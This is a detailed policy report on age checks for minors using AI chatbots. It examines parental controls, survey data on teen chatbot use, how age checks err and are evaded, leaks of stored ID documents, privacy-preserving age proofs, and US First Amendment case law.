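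Many parents don't know whether their teenager has any chatbot use to control. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did. 18% of parents said no, and about three in ten weren't sure. Since 36% of teenagers didn't report using chatbots, many of the parents who said no may well have been right. The parents who weren't sure are probably the larger problem. About four in ten parents had never discussed chatbots with their teenager.

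FOSI found a similar gap in 2026, when 27% of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week and 38% of children said they had. Neither survey shows how many parents know which chatbot their child uses. A parent who knows about ChatGPT may not know about a companion app on the same phone.

A parent's ignorance could matter most when a teenager turns to a chatbot for emotional support. In the same 2025 survey as McClain's, 12% of teenagers said they had done so (Pew Research Center, 2026). The published totals don't show whether their parents were among the 18% of parents who would accept this use.

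### Children whose parents do neither

If parents set no controls and don't know which chatbots their child uses, the child gets whatever the company provides by default. ChatGPT's default protections are now substantial. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), likely minors get the teenage version even if no parent has linked an account, and that version now includes break reminders. But children whom parental controls miss still depend on the deployer to determine their age, and a small companion app may have no such default.

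OpenAI sends its safety notifications only to parents with linked accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Instagram warns parents about repeated searches for suicide or self-harm only if they are enrolled in its supervision programme. In a crisis, these systems are therefore less likely to alert an adult about a 14-year-old whose parents pay little attention than about one whose parents already keep watch.

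These gaps partly follow income. McClain and colleagues found that 43% of parents in households earning less than $30,000 had talked to their teenager about chatbots, compared with 56% in higher-income households. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group that wants safety settings on by default, argues that children deserve protection even if they lack "highly-involved, tech-savvy caregivers" (NCOSE's *Internet Safety Month Victories*).

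It is harder to say how much worse off these children are. A 2023 research review cited in the California Assembly's paper found only one study comparing children's online experiences before and after their parents used controls, and that study found no effect. The American Bazaar reported that Meta's internal Project MYST, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, found no association between parental supervision and how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use. Neither result proves that controls are useless, since parents may supervise a child more closely because the child is already struggling. In FOSI's 2026 survey, between 81% and 86% of parents and children who used controls said the controls worked, but these figures measure users' satisfaction rather than children's safety.

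### Do parents want more control than they use?

Low uptake may show that parents cannot easily prevent harm in practice. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test requires someone who can weigh the costs and act, and a parent who has never heard of a companion app can do neither. Using parental controls also takes work. The California Assembly's paper cites a study in which teenagers used an average of 40 apps, and quotes the psychologist Jean Twenge, who called setting up controls on a Mac "a day-long exercise in frustration". FOSI itself suggests that parents may underuse the tools because they are difficult and time-consuming. In Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*, a 2025 survey of 3,054 American parents of children aged 12 and under, 42% said they could do better at managing screens.

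But parents may also leave controls off because they don't want them. Many prefer rules and conversation, which are less of a burden and don't feel like spying to a 16-year-old. *Balancing risk and reward* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that almost all parents were actively engaged in their children's online safety, most of them through rules. Sperry points to a 2000 US Supreme Court case about sexual content on cable television. Fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked their cable company to block the channels, yet the court would not infer that blocking at parents' request was ineffective, partly because the government hadn't shown that it would fail if more parents knew they could ask.

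Meta's optional "Take a Break" reminder for Instagram users had an adoption rate of 1.8%, according to internal documents that SBS described. That voluntary uptake rate doesn't show how many teenagers would have kept the reminders if they had been on by default from the start. The reminders are now on by default for teenagers and appear every 15 minutes, Platformer reported.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. A phone company could randomly assign families to one of three setup screens, which leave controls for chatbots off, turn them on, or make the parent choose before continuing. With invented numbers, the share of families with controls on a few months later might look like this:

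| Explanation for low uptake | Off at first | On at first | Parent must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most parents don't want controls | 30% | 35% | 32% |
| Most parents find them too much trouble or don't know about them | 30% | 85% | 65% |

Current surveys mostly measure something like the first column, which doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. In the experiment, researchers could also tell half the parents in each group which chatbots their child had used. If many of those parents then turned controls on, ignorance would be a larger part of the problem than effort.

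Texas may already be producing some of this evidence, because its consent requests also go to parents who never turned on parental controls. If many of those parents refuse companion chatbots, their failure to turn on controls was a poor guide to what they wanted. If they mostly approve the chatbots but leave requests for dictionaries and weather apps unanswered, Sperry's worry about the default looks justified. Apple and Google could publish how many requests were approved, refused or left unanswered for each type of app without identifying any family.

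## How many minors each check reaches and how often it errs

A parent in Texas gets a consent request when a teenager tries to download a chatbot app, but not when the teenager opens the same chatbot in a browser. The value of an app store's age check therefore depends on how teenagers access chatbots, which researchers have only partly measured.

### How teenagers reach chatbots

The best American data on children's use of AI apps come from families who pay for a parental monitoring service called Aura. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) tracked app use on the devices of 6,488 children between September 2024 and April 2025. Half of the 15- to 17-year-olds used a generative AI app at least once, as did 42% of those aged 13 and 14 and about 20% of those aged 10 to 12. The study did not capture use in browsers or voice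 conversations, so actual use was probably higher. Families who buy monitoring software are unusual, and the software may have kept some children away from chatbots.

A rough comparison suggests that most teenage chatbot users have at least tried an app. Across both teenage groups, 45% used one. In Pew Research Center's survey a few months later, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots. If the two samples matched, about 70% of teenage users would have used an installed app. But the samples don't match, and a teenager who tried the app once and now uses the website still counts as an app user. In the earlier invented example, the store was the cheaper place to check if more than about 56% of use went through installed apps, and the real share could be higher or lower than that.

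British data cover websites as well as apps. *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), by Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each. Overall, 55% of the children opened a standalone AI service, and 72% of those aged 13 and 14 did. These figures combine apps and websites. Ofcom couldn't measure use on Chromebooks or computers that stay at school, or use of chatbots inside other services, such as Snapchat's.

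Companion chatbots matter more than their user numbers suggest. Only 2% of the British children opened Character.AI, but those who did spent an average of almost three hours on it in the month, compared with about one hour for ChatGPT users. Younger children also use chatbots for more than homework. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) classified what 3,363 children in Aura families typed into chatbot apps, counting each child's use of one app on one day as a unit. Sexual role play appeared in 15% of these units and was relatively more common among younger users.

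School devices are a bigger gap than most proposals allow for. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, surveyed 1,030 high school students in summer 2025, according to GovTech. In CDT's announcement, which appears in Education Writers Association's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, 31% of students said they had had personal conversations with AI on a device, tool or software from their school. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) instead gave 31% as a share of the students who had personal conversations, which would be fewer people. Either way, many teenagers have personal conversations with chatbots on systems no parent set up. Schools have their pupils' birth dates, so they could supply a better age band than many family phones do, if the operating system let an administrator enter it.

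Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in late 2025 for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Two-thirds had used a chatbot, and 28% of those had used Meta's, which is built into apps such as Instagram. A parent who approved Instagram years ago never received a separate request to approve the chatbot.

| Route to the chatbot | What surveys and tracking show about minors | Who can check or signal age |
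|---|---|---|
| App on the child's own device | 42% of those aged 13 to 14 and 50% of those aged 15 to 17, in American families with monitoring software | App store, operating system, deployer |
| Browser | No separate figures in these studies | Deployer |
| School device or software | 31% of high school students, or of those who have personal AI conversations | Deployer, school |
| Shared account | 16% of American minors who had used any online service while under age | Deployer, if it checks the person and not just the account |
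| Chatbot inside another app | 28% of American minors who use chatbots have used Meta's | Deployer, with a signal if the surrounding app requests one |

The deployer appears in every row. This is the main argument for making it responsible for blocking, because a teenager refused by an app can switch to the website, which the deployer also runs. The model provider also processes text from every route, but it normally doesn't learn users' ages.

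Partial coverage is less of a problem when an age signal is used to set safer defaults. A teenager who gets a slightly restricted ChatGPT app on their phone may never bother to switch to the website, so an operating system signal can help even if it reaches only apps.

### Faces, documents and birth dates

Facial age estimation works on any device with a camera, but it is too imprecise to separate people just under an age limit from those just over it. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs and found that the average error on visa photos had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 in 2014. The best products are probably more accurate now. During Australia's trial of age assurance technology in 2025, the broadcaster ABC reported that face scans could estimate school students' ages within an 18-month range in only 85% of cases.

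A service can compensate for errors by requiring users to look clearly older than the legal age, a threshold Ofcom calls a challenge age. If, as a simplification, errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, the average error is about 3.2 years, close to the American figure.

| True age | Accepted as an adult if the estimate must be at least 18 | Accepted if the estimate must be at least 25 |
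|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 69% | 11% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 89% |

Raising the challenge age to 25 stops almost all the 17-year-olds, but it turns away nearly nine in ten 20-year-olds, who then have to prove their age some other way. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no system can keep out every minor without blocking large numbers of adults. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that some British services had not used a challenge age, so 17-year-olds may have had a good chance of passing.

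Face scans are even less suitable for the narrower age bands in American laws. The band from 13 to 15 covers three years, about the size of the average error in the American test, so a scan could easily place a 14-year-old in the band above or below. A deployer will therefore find face scans more useful for keeping young children out of an adult service than for giving 14- and 16-year-olds different settings.

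Documents are much more precise, if the user has one and it belongs to them. Rescorla and colleagues point out that minors are especially likely to have no government ID. If the threshold is 18, a 15-year-old without ID is still correctly treated as under 18, but if the threshold is 16, a 16-year-old who doesn't drive or travel may be unable to prove their age. For thresholds below 18, Rescorla and colleagues expect a parent's consent or declaration to be the most practical option in many cases. That favours the operating system for safer defaults that vary by age band, since a parent can enter the birth date there once.

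Children's declarations of their own age are unreliable. In Thorn's survey, 47% of minors had used a service before they were old enough, and 63% of that group, or about 30% of all the minors surveyed, had misstated their age.

Parents should do better, but there seems to be no published measurement of how often they enter the wrong date during device setup. In the Aura data, parents had registered 98 of the 3,363 chatbot users as under 10, including eight as one-year-olds. Maheux and colleagues suspect that some of these parents mistyped the date or that someone else in the family was using the device. Eight is a small number, but only obviously wrong ages show up this way, and a 13-year-old registered as 16 would go unnoticed. These parents also cared enough to pay for monitoring, so others may be less careful.

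Ofcom found that social media platforms' age inference systems varied in performance and that some may have failed to identify large numbers of children. It tells services to replace or supplement inference unless they can prove that it works. A deployer could still use inference to choose who gets safer defaults, where a mistake does less harm, but it is a weak basis for blocking users.

### What the errors add up to

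Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 1,000 of them minors, and its check has the same invented error rates as in the ChatGPT example, missing 10% of minors and refusing 5% of adults. It would refuse 900 minors and 450 adults, so a third of the people it refused would be adults.

If the check covers only 60% of users because the rest arrive by another route, it stops 540 minors and refuses 270 adults. One in three refusals is still wrong, so an audit of the refusals would look just as good, even though the number of minors who get in rises from 100 to 460.

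Evasion also changes the share. If a fifth of the 540 minors evade the check, it stops the other 432. It still blocks the 270 adults, unless they evade it too.

| | Minors stopped | Minors who get in | Adults refused | Wrong refusals as a share of all who stay refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets the check | 900 | 100 | 450 | 33% |
| 60% of users meet it | 540 | 460 | 270 | 33% |
| 60% meet it, and a fifth of the refused minors get around it | 432 | 568 | 270 | 38% |

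In this example, raising coverage from 60% to 100% stops 360 more minors but also refuses 180 more adults. Making the check perfect for minors at 60% coverage would stop only 60 more minors. A legislature choosing where to put a blocking duty should therefore care more about how many users the check reaches than about a few points of accuracy, which is another reason to put the duty on the deployer.

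If a service blocks minors, adults mistaken for minors lose access until they can prove their age. Many of them could tolerate a teenage version with safer defaults for a day or two, but only the deployer can offer that version.

### How children get around checks

The largest recent survey on evasion comes from Britain, where the government commissioned BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026). It surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May. Of these, 39% said they had got around an age check at least once, and another 14% said they had tried and failed.

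Most of this circumvention involved the weakest checks. Ofcom's own report says that circumvention "appears low", but warns that children may not admit to it. This conflicts less than it seems to with BMG's 39%, because that figure includes children who ticked a box or typed a false birth date. Only 45% of the children had ever encountered a stronger check, such as a face scan, an ID upload or a payment card. Of those who had pretended to be someone old enough, 11% had used a parent's or relative's ID, or under 3% of all the children surveyed.

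An adult's help can defeat a check at any layer. In Thorn's American survey, 19% of the minors who had used a service while underage had someone older help them create the account. In Britain, 10% of the children who had got around a check learned how from a parent or guardian. A deployer could scan the user's face again later to catch a borrowed account, but Rescorla and colleagues note that stopping this help completely would take a biometric check at every use. Checking that often would be hard to justify for a chatbot with safer defaults, though perhaps not for one that sells sexual role play.

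A virtual private network (VPN) hides a device's location, which lets users avoid age checks that are required in only some places. If a visitor appears to be in a country or state without an age law, the website skips the check. About 10% of the British children said they had got around a check by changing their apparent location. VPNs work less well against apps, which can read the phone's location if the user has given permission. An age band stored on the phone also stays the same wherever the user appears to be, which gives the operating system one advantage over a deployer's website for both blocking and safer defaults.

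A store or operating system check on a teenager's phone does not cover other devices that nobody has set up for a child, such as a friend's laptop or an old tablet registered to an adult. A deployer can recognise the teenager's account on all of them. The teenager can avoid this by opening a new account, so account recognition helps more when the service only applies safer defaults, because the teenager can then keep using the existing account and has a reason to keep its history.

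Many children avoid age checks by going to services without one. In BMG's survey, 53% had deliberately chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check or because its check looked easy to beat. A responsible deployer can't stop a rival from ignoring the law, but an app store could remove the rival's app and a model provider could cut off its access to the model. This is a good reason to give app stores and model providers a backup duty to block services that a regulator has identified, without making them check every user.

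BMG also asked the children who had got around a check what would deter them, and 44% chose checks that are harder to beat, 40% a permanent ban and 39% a message to their parents. Few deployers know who a child's parents are, so messages to parents would work best through the family accounts that Apple and Google run, or through linked accounts like OpenAI's.

### What happened when checks became compulsory

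Britain has the most evidence, mostly about pornography. Its strictest duties took effect in July 2025. The 32 services that gave Ofcom figures completed over 69 million age checks in the second half of that year, 23 times as many as in the first half. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) reports that, among children whom a service had asked to prove their age, the share who faced a check that Ofcom considers highly effective rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026.

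The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reported that visits to popular pornography sites fell sharply as soon as the rules began. The fall may be partly due to adults who didn't want to send a face scan or an ID. Daily use of VPN apps also doubled to around 1.5 million before falling to 900,000 by November. BMG notes that nobody could tell whether adults or children caused the spike.

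Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) found that 8% of the same 701 children, aged 8 to 14, visited a pornography site in 28 days. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Two-thirds of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left. But 47% of the 257 sites the children visited had pornography that anyone could view.

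Some children kept looking until they found a site without a check. Five children visited pornography sites in both this study and an earlier one, and four of them visited more sites after the rules began. A 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub visited 25 sites and spent nearly half his time on one without a check. These are anecdotes, and Ofcom changed its methods between the studies, so it can't say how much the law reduced the pornography children saw. The tracking does show that a site's own check can stop a child at that site, but that one site without a check is enough to undo the benefit. Companion chatbots may be easier to police because there are far fewer well-known ones than pornography sites.

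Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on December 10, 2025. In January 2026 the regulator, eSafety, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The figure shows that companies acted, but not how many children lost access, since one teenager may have several accounts and may open another the next day. It also doesn't count the under-16s the platforms missed.

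In the most careful study of the American states, David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in states that had passed age verification laws for pornography with searches in a weighted mix of states that hadn't. They found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%. The comparison strengthens the evidence that the laws caused these changes. But the search data don't include people's ages or whether they visited the sites.

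All of this evidence concerns blocking, and nearly all of it concerns checks by the service itself. There seems to be no comparable study of how the Texas law has affected teenagers' chatbot use since June, and the chatbot laws in California and New York that require age checks haven't started. These studies also don't measure how many teenagers leave when they get a safer version instead of a refusal. OpenAI could partly answer this from its own records by comparing how often teenagers used ChatGPT before and after it moved them to the teenage settings.

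## Where identity data collects and what happens when it leaks

OpenAI's records of how teenagers use ChatGPT could show whether safer defaults work, but thieves and the police might also want them. An age check can add a passport photo or face scan to those records. A law that sets where the check happens also determines which company holds the photo or scan, and whether that company can also read the user's conversations.

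### Who learns what

*Age Verification Architecture* (Knodel, Scalone and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for internet engineers, compares intermediaries by how well they could restrict access by age and how much privacy users would lose. For a chatbot, much of the privacy loss depends on who could link a person's legal name to what they typed.

Wherever the check sits, the deployer sees the conversation, and so does the model provider if it is a different company. The age check adds the following:

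| Who checks age | Who receives a document or face scan | Who could match a legal identity to conversations |
|---|---|---|
| App store | The store or a firm it hires | The store and the deployer, if they combined records |
| Operating system, from a typed birth date | Nobody | Nobody, from the age check alone |
| Deployer, by itself | The deployer | The deployer alone |
| Deployer, through a verification provider | The verification provider | The two firms, if they combined records |
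| Model provider | The model provider | The model provider alone, for every app that uses its model |
| Parents, with controls on the device | Nobody | Nobody outside the family |

When a service hires a verification provider, the provider learns who the user is and which service they want to use, while the service learns only whether they are in the right age range. As Rescorla and colleagues point out, no technical barrier stops the two companies from matching their records later, and the user can't tell whether they have.

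Having the model provider check age would be worst for privacy, because one company would hold people's identity documents alongside their conversations from many apps. Asking users to type their birth date collects the least data but is the easiest check to fake.

Many users have already identified themselves, for example by paying for ChatGPT with a credit card, so an ID check gives OpenAI little new information about them. The company learns much more when it checks the ID of someone who signed up with a throwaway email address to talk about their drinking.

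### A name attached to a conversation

A pornography site has a record of what a visitor watched. A chatbot company may have months of messages in which a user describes an illness, an affair or a plan to leave a violent partner. If those messages leak with only a nickname attached, the user can deny having written them. If the user's driver's licence leaks with them, denial is much harder, and a blackmailer can see where the user lives.

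OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its users discuss suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If a similar service leaked a week of conversations from a million users, the leak would include such discussions from about 1,500 people.

The dating safety app Tea had a similar leak in 2025, losing about 13,000 ID photos and selfies, according to Arroyo. Tea had collected them mainly to confirm users' identity and gender, not their age. Women used the app to warn each other about dangerous men, and anyone who had posted about a violent former boyfriend had good reason to stay anonymous.

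Adults who fear such a leak may say less to a chatbot or stop using it, and American law gives some protection to anonymous speech. Age inference avoids asking adults for documents, and the Age Verification Providers Association argues that it generally uses data people have already given the service (AVPA, 2026). But inference gives a chatbot company a reason to keep old conversations, since deleting them after a month leaves less data for predicting a user's age.

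### What leaked, and why companies still had it

An intruder gained access to ID photos that users of Discord, a chat platform, had sent to appeal decisions about their age. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) put the number of affected users at about 70,000. The intruder had broken into the systems of 5CA, a customer support contractor, and may also have seen names, email addresses and messages to support staff. A notice that Discord filed in Massachusetts indicates that the intruder had access for about two days in September 2025.

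The hackers claimed to have over 2 million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that such figures were wrong and part of an attempt to extort money.

Discord stressed that this was "not a breach of Discord", but that distinction does little to help users who sent Discord their driver's licences. 5CA failed to keep the intruder out, but Discord had chosen to let a support contractor handle the IDs. Arroyo adds that both Discord and Tea were telling users at the time that they deleted ID photos after verification.

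Persona, the firm that handles ChatGPT's age appeals, could build up a similar store of selfies and IDs if it kept them.

A much larger leak came to light on September 1, 2026. Krebs on Security (2026), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that a criminal marketplace called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licences, including his own. He asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to search for their licences and found nine. The timestamps on several images matched Hertz car rentals, and the timestamp on another matched a trip that included a cannabis shop. These matches led him to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for such businesses.

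IDScan confirmed a breach three days later in a notice on its website. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the page included an instruction to search engines not to list it. The company's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) now says an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from April 4 to September 2, but the sellers claimed they had been copying data for over a year.

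The number of victims is also in dispute. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that IDScan gave Illinois a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people, and *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports a filing that listed 13 million. Some of the gap may come from people whose licences IDScan scanned many times, but IDScan had not seen all the stolen data and didn't explain its estimate. Fifteen million people would be about 6% of America's roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so it would be surprising for Krebs to find nine of them in such a small group, even if his friends travel more than most people.

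IDScan still had the scans because it kept them by default. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) cites documentation saying that new customers' accounts retained every record and that customers on the cheapest plan could not change this. Only more expensive plans included automatic deletion. Caesars Entertainment, a casino company, said it had stopped using the service in February 2025 and had never authorised IDScan to retain data from its accounts.

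IDScan is mostly to blame because it failed to secure the files and charged extra for the option that would have protected people. Its customers share some of the blame, because a cannabis shop needs to know whether a buyer is old enough but has little use for a picture of their licence a year later.

These were mostly checks at shops and rental counters, not on chatbots, but the industries that handle the two kinds of checks overlap. In November, members of Congress from both parties wrote to IDScan and four other verification companies, including Persona, asking how they store and share data.

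Verification providers that work mainly online have had security problems too. Arroyo reports that AU10TIX, an Israeli company whose customers included TikTok and Uber, stored administrators' login details so carelessly that users' information was vulnerable for over a year.

A leak can also make later age checks less reliable. The stolen record of Krebs's licence included infrared and ultraviolet images, which document readers use to detect fakes. Experts warned him that forgers could use such images to make fake licences that pass automated checks.

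### One large store of documents or many small ones

Suppose a million people each show a document to five services, and each service has a 1% chance every year of losing everything it holds. The services hold five million copies in total, so their expected loss is 50,000 records a year. If everyone instead shows the document to one company with the same 1% risk, the expected loss falls to 10,000 records a year, but that company could still lose all million records at once.

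The pattern of leaks differs as well. Suppose there are 500 services with 10,000 customers each, and their risks are independent.

| | 500 services | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | Over 99% | 1% |
| Records lost in each leak | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected loss per year | 50,000 | 10,000 |

When many services hold identity data, small leaks happen almost every year. Legislators may come to think the system is safe if one company holds all the data, because most years pass without a leak.

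The risks are unlikely to be equal in practice. A company with a million licences is a more attractive target than a start-up with 10,000, but it can also afford better security. Its expected loss would match that of the 500 services only if its chance of a breach were 5% a year, five times that of each service.

The 500 risks may not be independent either. If every service hires the same verification provider, all their users' documents end up in one store. IDScan had roughly 4,000 customers, and a thief who got into its cloud didn't have to break into any customer's systems.

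Some leaked records also do more damage than others. If a leaked licence does 1 unit of damage and a licence attached to someone's conversations does 4, then 500 chatbot companies that keep both licences and conversations can expect 200,000 units of damage a year, compared with 10,000 for a single verification provider that never sees a conversation. On these assumptions, a deployer that must have documents checked should pay a specialist to do it, provided the specialist doesn't keep them.

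### Checking on the device and deleting afterwards

Identity data is safest when it never leaves the user's phone. For a face scan, the phone can take the picture, estimate the user's age, delete the image, and send the chatbot only "over 18", so no company receives a photo that could leak.

The company has to trust the phone. Rescorla and colleagues note that people who can install any software can bypass the camera and send forged video, which is easier on a laptop than on most phones. This risk may be acceptable for safer defaults, which give teenagers less reason to cheat.

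If a document has to leave the phone, deleting it quickly limits the damage from a leak. Suppose a provider checks a million documents a year at a steady rate. A leak could expose about 19,000 documents if the provider deletes each one after a week, compared with a million if it keeps each one for a year.

Deletion protects less data when an intruder keeps their access. IDScan's dates imply access for 151 days. Someone with access for that long could copy documents as they arrived and take about 430,000 despite the weekly deletion. Krebs saw the number of licences on Nexus grow by nearly 400,000 in 24 hours, which suggests that the thieves were collecting new scans continuously.

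Users also can't see whether a company has deleted their data as promised. Legal limits on retention could help, but they vary by US state. Illinois makes cannabis shops scan every customer's ID and sets no limit on how long anyone may keep the image. Kentucky forbids platforms and verification providers to retain identifying information from age checks, and Arizona has a similar rule for adult websites. Krebs reports that, in a study of 26 companies that sell ID-scanning products, ten published nothing about how long they keep the images.

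The FTC's policy statement on age checks tells companies to delete the data promptly, but three advocacy groups complained that the statement "sets a weak federal floor" for handling it (EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026)). European law goes further. Lueks and colleagues conclude that the EU's data protection and platform rules together push companies away from central databases of identity documents and towards pseudonymous age tokens, which carry a code instead of a name.

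### Proving age without showing a document

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they are over 18 without giving a name or birth date. For a chatbot, it could work like this:

1. A government office or a bank checks the person's identity once and puts a digital credential on their phone. The credential contains a birth date and a digital signature, which shows that it is genuine.
2. The chatbot company asks the phone for proof that the user is at least 18, and sends a random number with the request.
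3. The phone calculates a proof that it holds a credential with a valid signature and a birth date at least 18 years ago. The proof includes the random number but reveals neither the birth date nor the signature.
4. The chatbot company checks the proof with a public key from the issuer. Because every request has a different random number, nobody can copy an old proof and use it again.

The signature needs to stay hidden. If the phone showed each service the same signed statement, companies could use the signature as a serial number to track someone from one service to another.

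The European Commission's age verification app, released as a prototype in 2025, reads a passport or national electronic ID and tells services only the user's age category. Its first published design relied mainly on batches of signed tokens that the app uses once each, so two services that compare tokens can't tell that they have the same visitor. The issuer could still recognise its own signatures if a service showed them to it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which are more complex, prevent this. Google added such proofs to its Wallet app in 2025 and published the code for others to use.

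In April 2026 the security consultant Paul Moore reported that someone able to edit the EU app's files on a phone could reset the app's PIN and use the proof of age stored there. The flaw might help a teenager who had a parent's phone, but it wouldn't tell a chatbot company who the user was.

Even a perfect proof hides a person's identity only during the age check. If the user then logs in with a work email address and pays by card, the chatbot company still knows who they are. Repeated proofs can also reveal a user's birthday, as repeated requests for an age band can.

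Secrecy also makes credential sharing harder to detect. If a 19-year-old let 200 teenagers use his credential, the company would receive 200 valid proofs with nothing to connect them. Designers can tie the credential to a security chip in one phone, but the system may then depend on Apple and Google. AVPA replies that wallets in web browsers can avoid that dependence.

The method also doesn't help much when a 15-year-old with no ID needs to prove that she is not 12. It works best for a chatbot that gives everyone the teenage version until they prove they are adults, because then only adults need a credential.

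### The scientists' letter

On March 2, 2026, more than 400 computer scientists published an open letter warning that age checks "might cause more harm than good". The technology blog Techdirt later counted 438 signers from 32 countries. According to *Computer Scientists Caution Against Internet Age-Verification Mandates* (Tuccille, 2026), the signers argued that services, their contractors or thieves could misuse the data, and cited the Discord leak as an example. They recommended helping parents block unsuitable apps and content on the device, which would not require services to check anyone's age.

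AVPA replied that the letter's assessment of age assurance is based on the worst designs. AVPA pointed to "double blind" systems, which hide the user's identity from the service and the service from the verification provider.

AVPA is right that engineers can build private age checks, but the scientists describe more accurately what most people encounter. Rescorla and colleagues find that the most widely used systems still require people to trust the verification provider with their name or face. Legislators cannot assume that the market will fix this, since IDScan's customers had to pay more to have data deleted. A law that requires age checks could also require that they be private, at least where adults can readily get a suitable credential.

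The scientists also worried that whoever decides which age controls are required, or enforces them, gains influence over what people can see online, which a government could use for censorship. This objection is stronger against checks by the operating system or app store than against checks by a deployer. Once every app on a phone can receive an age band, a later legislature could order news or health apps to act on it too. A companion chatbot's own age check is much harder to repurpose.

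Police may also find a verification provider's files useful. If investigators have a conversation from an anonymous account, the provider may be able to tell them whose licence was used to verify it. Arroyo warns that law enforcement requests can also lead providers to keep data after they would normally delete it. A provider that issued a credential for zero-knowledge proofs could tell police much less, because it wouldn't know where the person had used it.

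### People without documents

About 21 million American citizens of voting age have no unexpired driver's licence, and 7 million have no unexpired government photo ID, according to an analysis that Arroyo cites. A larger estimate of 34.5 million without up-to-date ID probably uses a stricter test, such as requiring a current address. Many of the roughly 13.7 million undocumented immigrants also lack American identification. Worldwide, about 850 million people have no ID.

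AVPA says that services can avoid excluding people by offering several methods, including payment cards, phone numbers, face scans and a professional who vouches for the user. It notes that older adults usually pass a face scan easily. That helps a 70-year-old who has stopped driving, but it helps a 20-year-old who has never driven much less, because most 20-year-olds would fail a scan that accepts only people who look at least 25. A 20-year-old without documents or a credit card may have no other way to prove their age.

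Offering several methods also protects privacy if people can choose between them. Rescorla and colleagues recommend letting users pick the most private method available to them, rather than making everyone try the methods in a fixed order. Without other options, zero-knowledge proofs could make exclusion worse, because they require both a recognised identity and a device that can store the credential.

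How much someone loses when they can't prove their age depends on which layer checks it. If a companion chatbot can't verify a 20-year-old who has no ID, he loses access to that app or gets its teenage version. If an app store in Texas can't verify him, he may also be unable to download other apps, such as his bank's.

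## What US courts have allowed

Age checks can keep adults from lawful speech, for example by stopping a 20-year-old without ID from downloading a newspaper's app. Companies and users have therefore challenged age-check laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts have reached different results for pornography sites, app stores and social networks, and have said very little about chatbots.

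### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

A court first decides how closely to examine a law. Under strict scrutiny, which normally applies to laws that target protected speech because of its content, the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

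The outcome often depends on which test the court applies, because almost every age check has a less restrictive alternative, such as parental controls. Under strict scrutiny, the state has to show that the alternative would not work well enough. It can win without showing this under intermediate scrutiny. Gaps in coverage also matter more under strict scrutiny. If teenagers can avoid an app store's check by opening a browser, a court applying that test may conclude that the law achieves too little to justify its burden, whereas intermediate scrutiny allows a state to address only part of a problem.

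### From *Reno* to *Free Speech Coalition*

In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the parts of the Communications Decency Act that made it a crime to show indecent material to minors online. A website could defend itself by requiring a credit card or an adult ID number, but the Court found that most non-commercial sites could not afford such checks. Those sites would have had to censor themselves for everyone, and the government may not limit adults to what is fit for children.

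*Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) concerned the Child Online Protection Act, Congress's second attempt. The Court voted five to four to keep the law blocked because the government had not shown that filters on a family's own computer would work less well. ICLE cites Sperry's view that the Court was implicitly looking for the least-cost avoider. This reading goes a little far, because the justices compared how much speech each option restricted and did not consider the time parents would spend setting up filters.

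*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) was about minors' own rights. California had banned shops from selling or renting violent video games to minors, though parents could still buy them. The Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down, partly because the state's studies did not prove that the games made children aggressive. California argued that the law helped parents, but the Court described it as "governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto".

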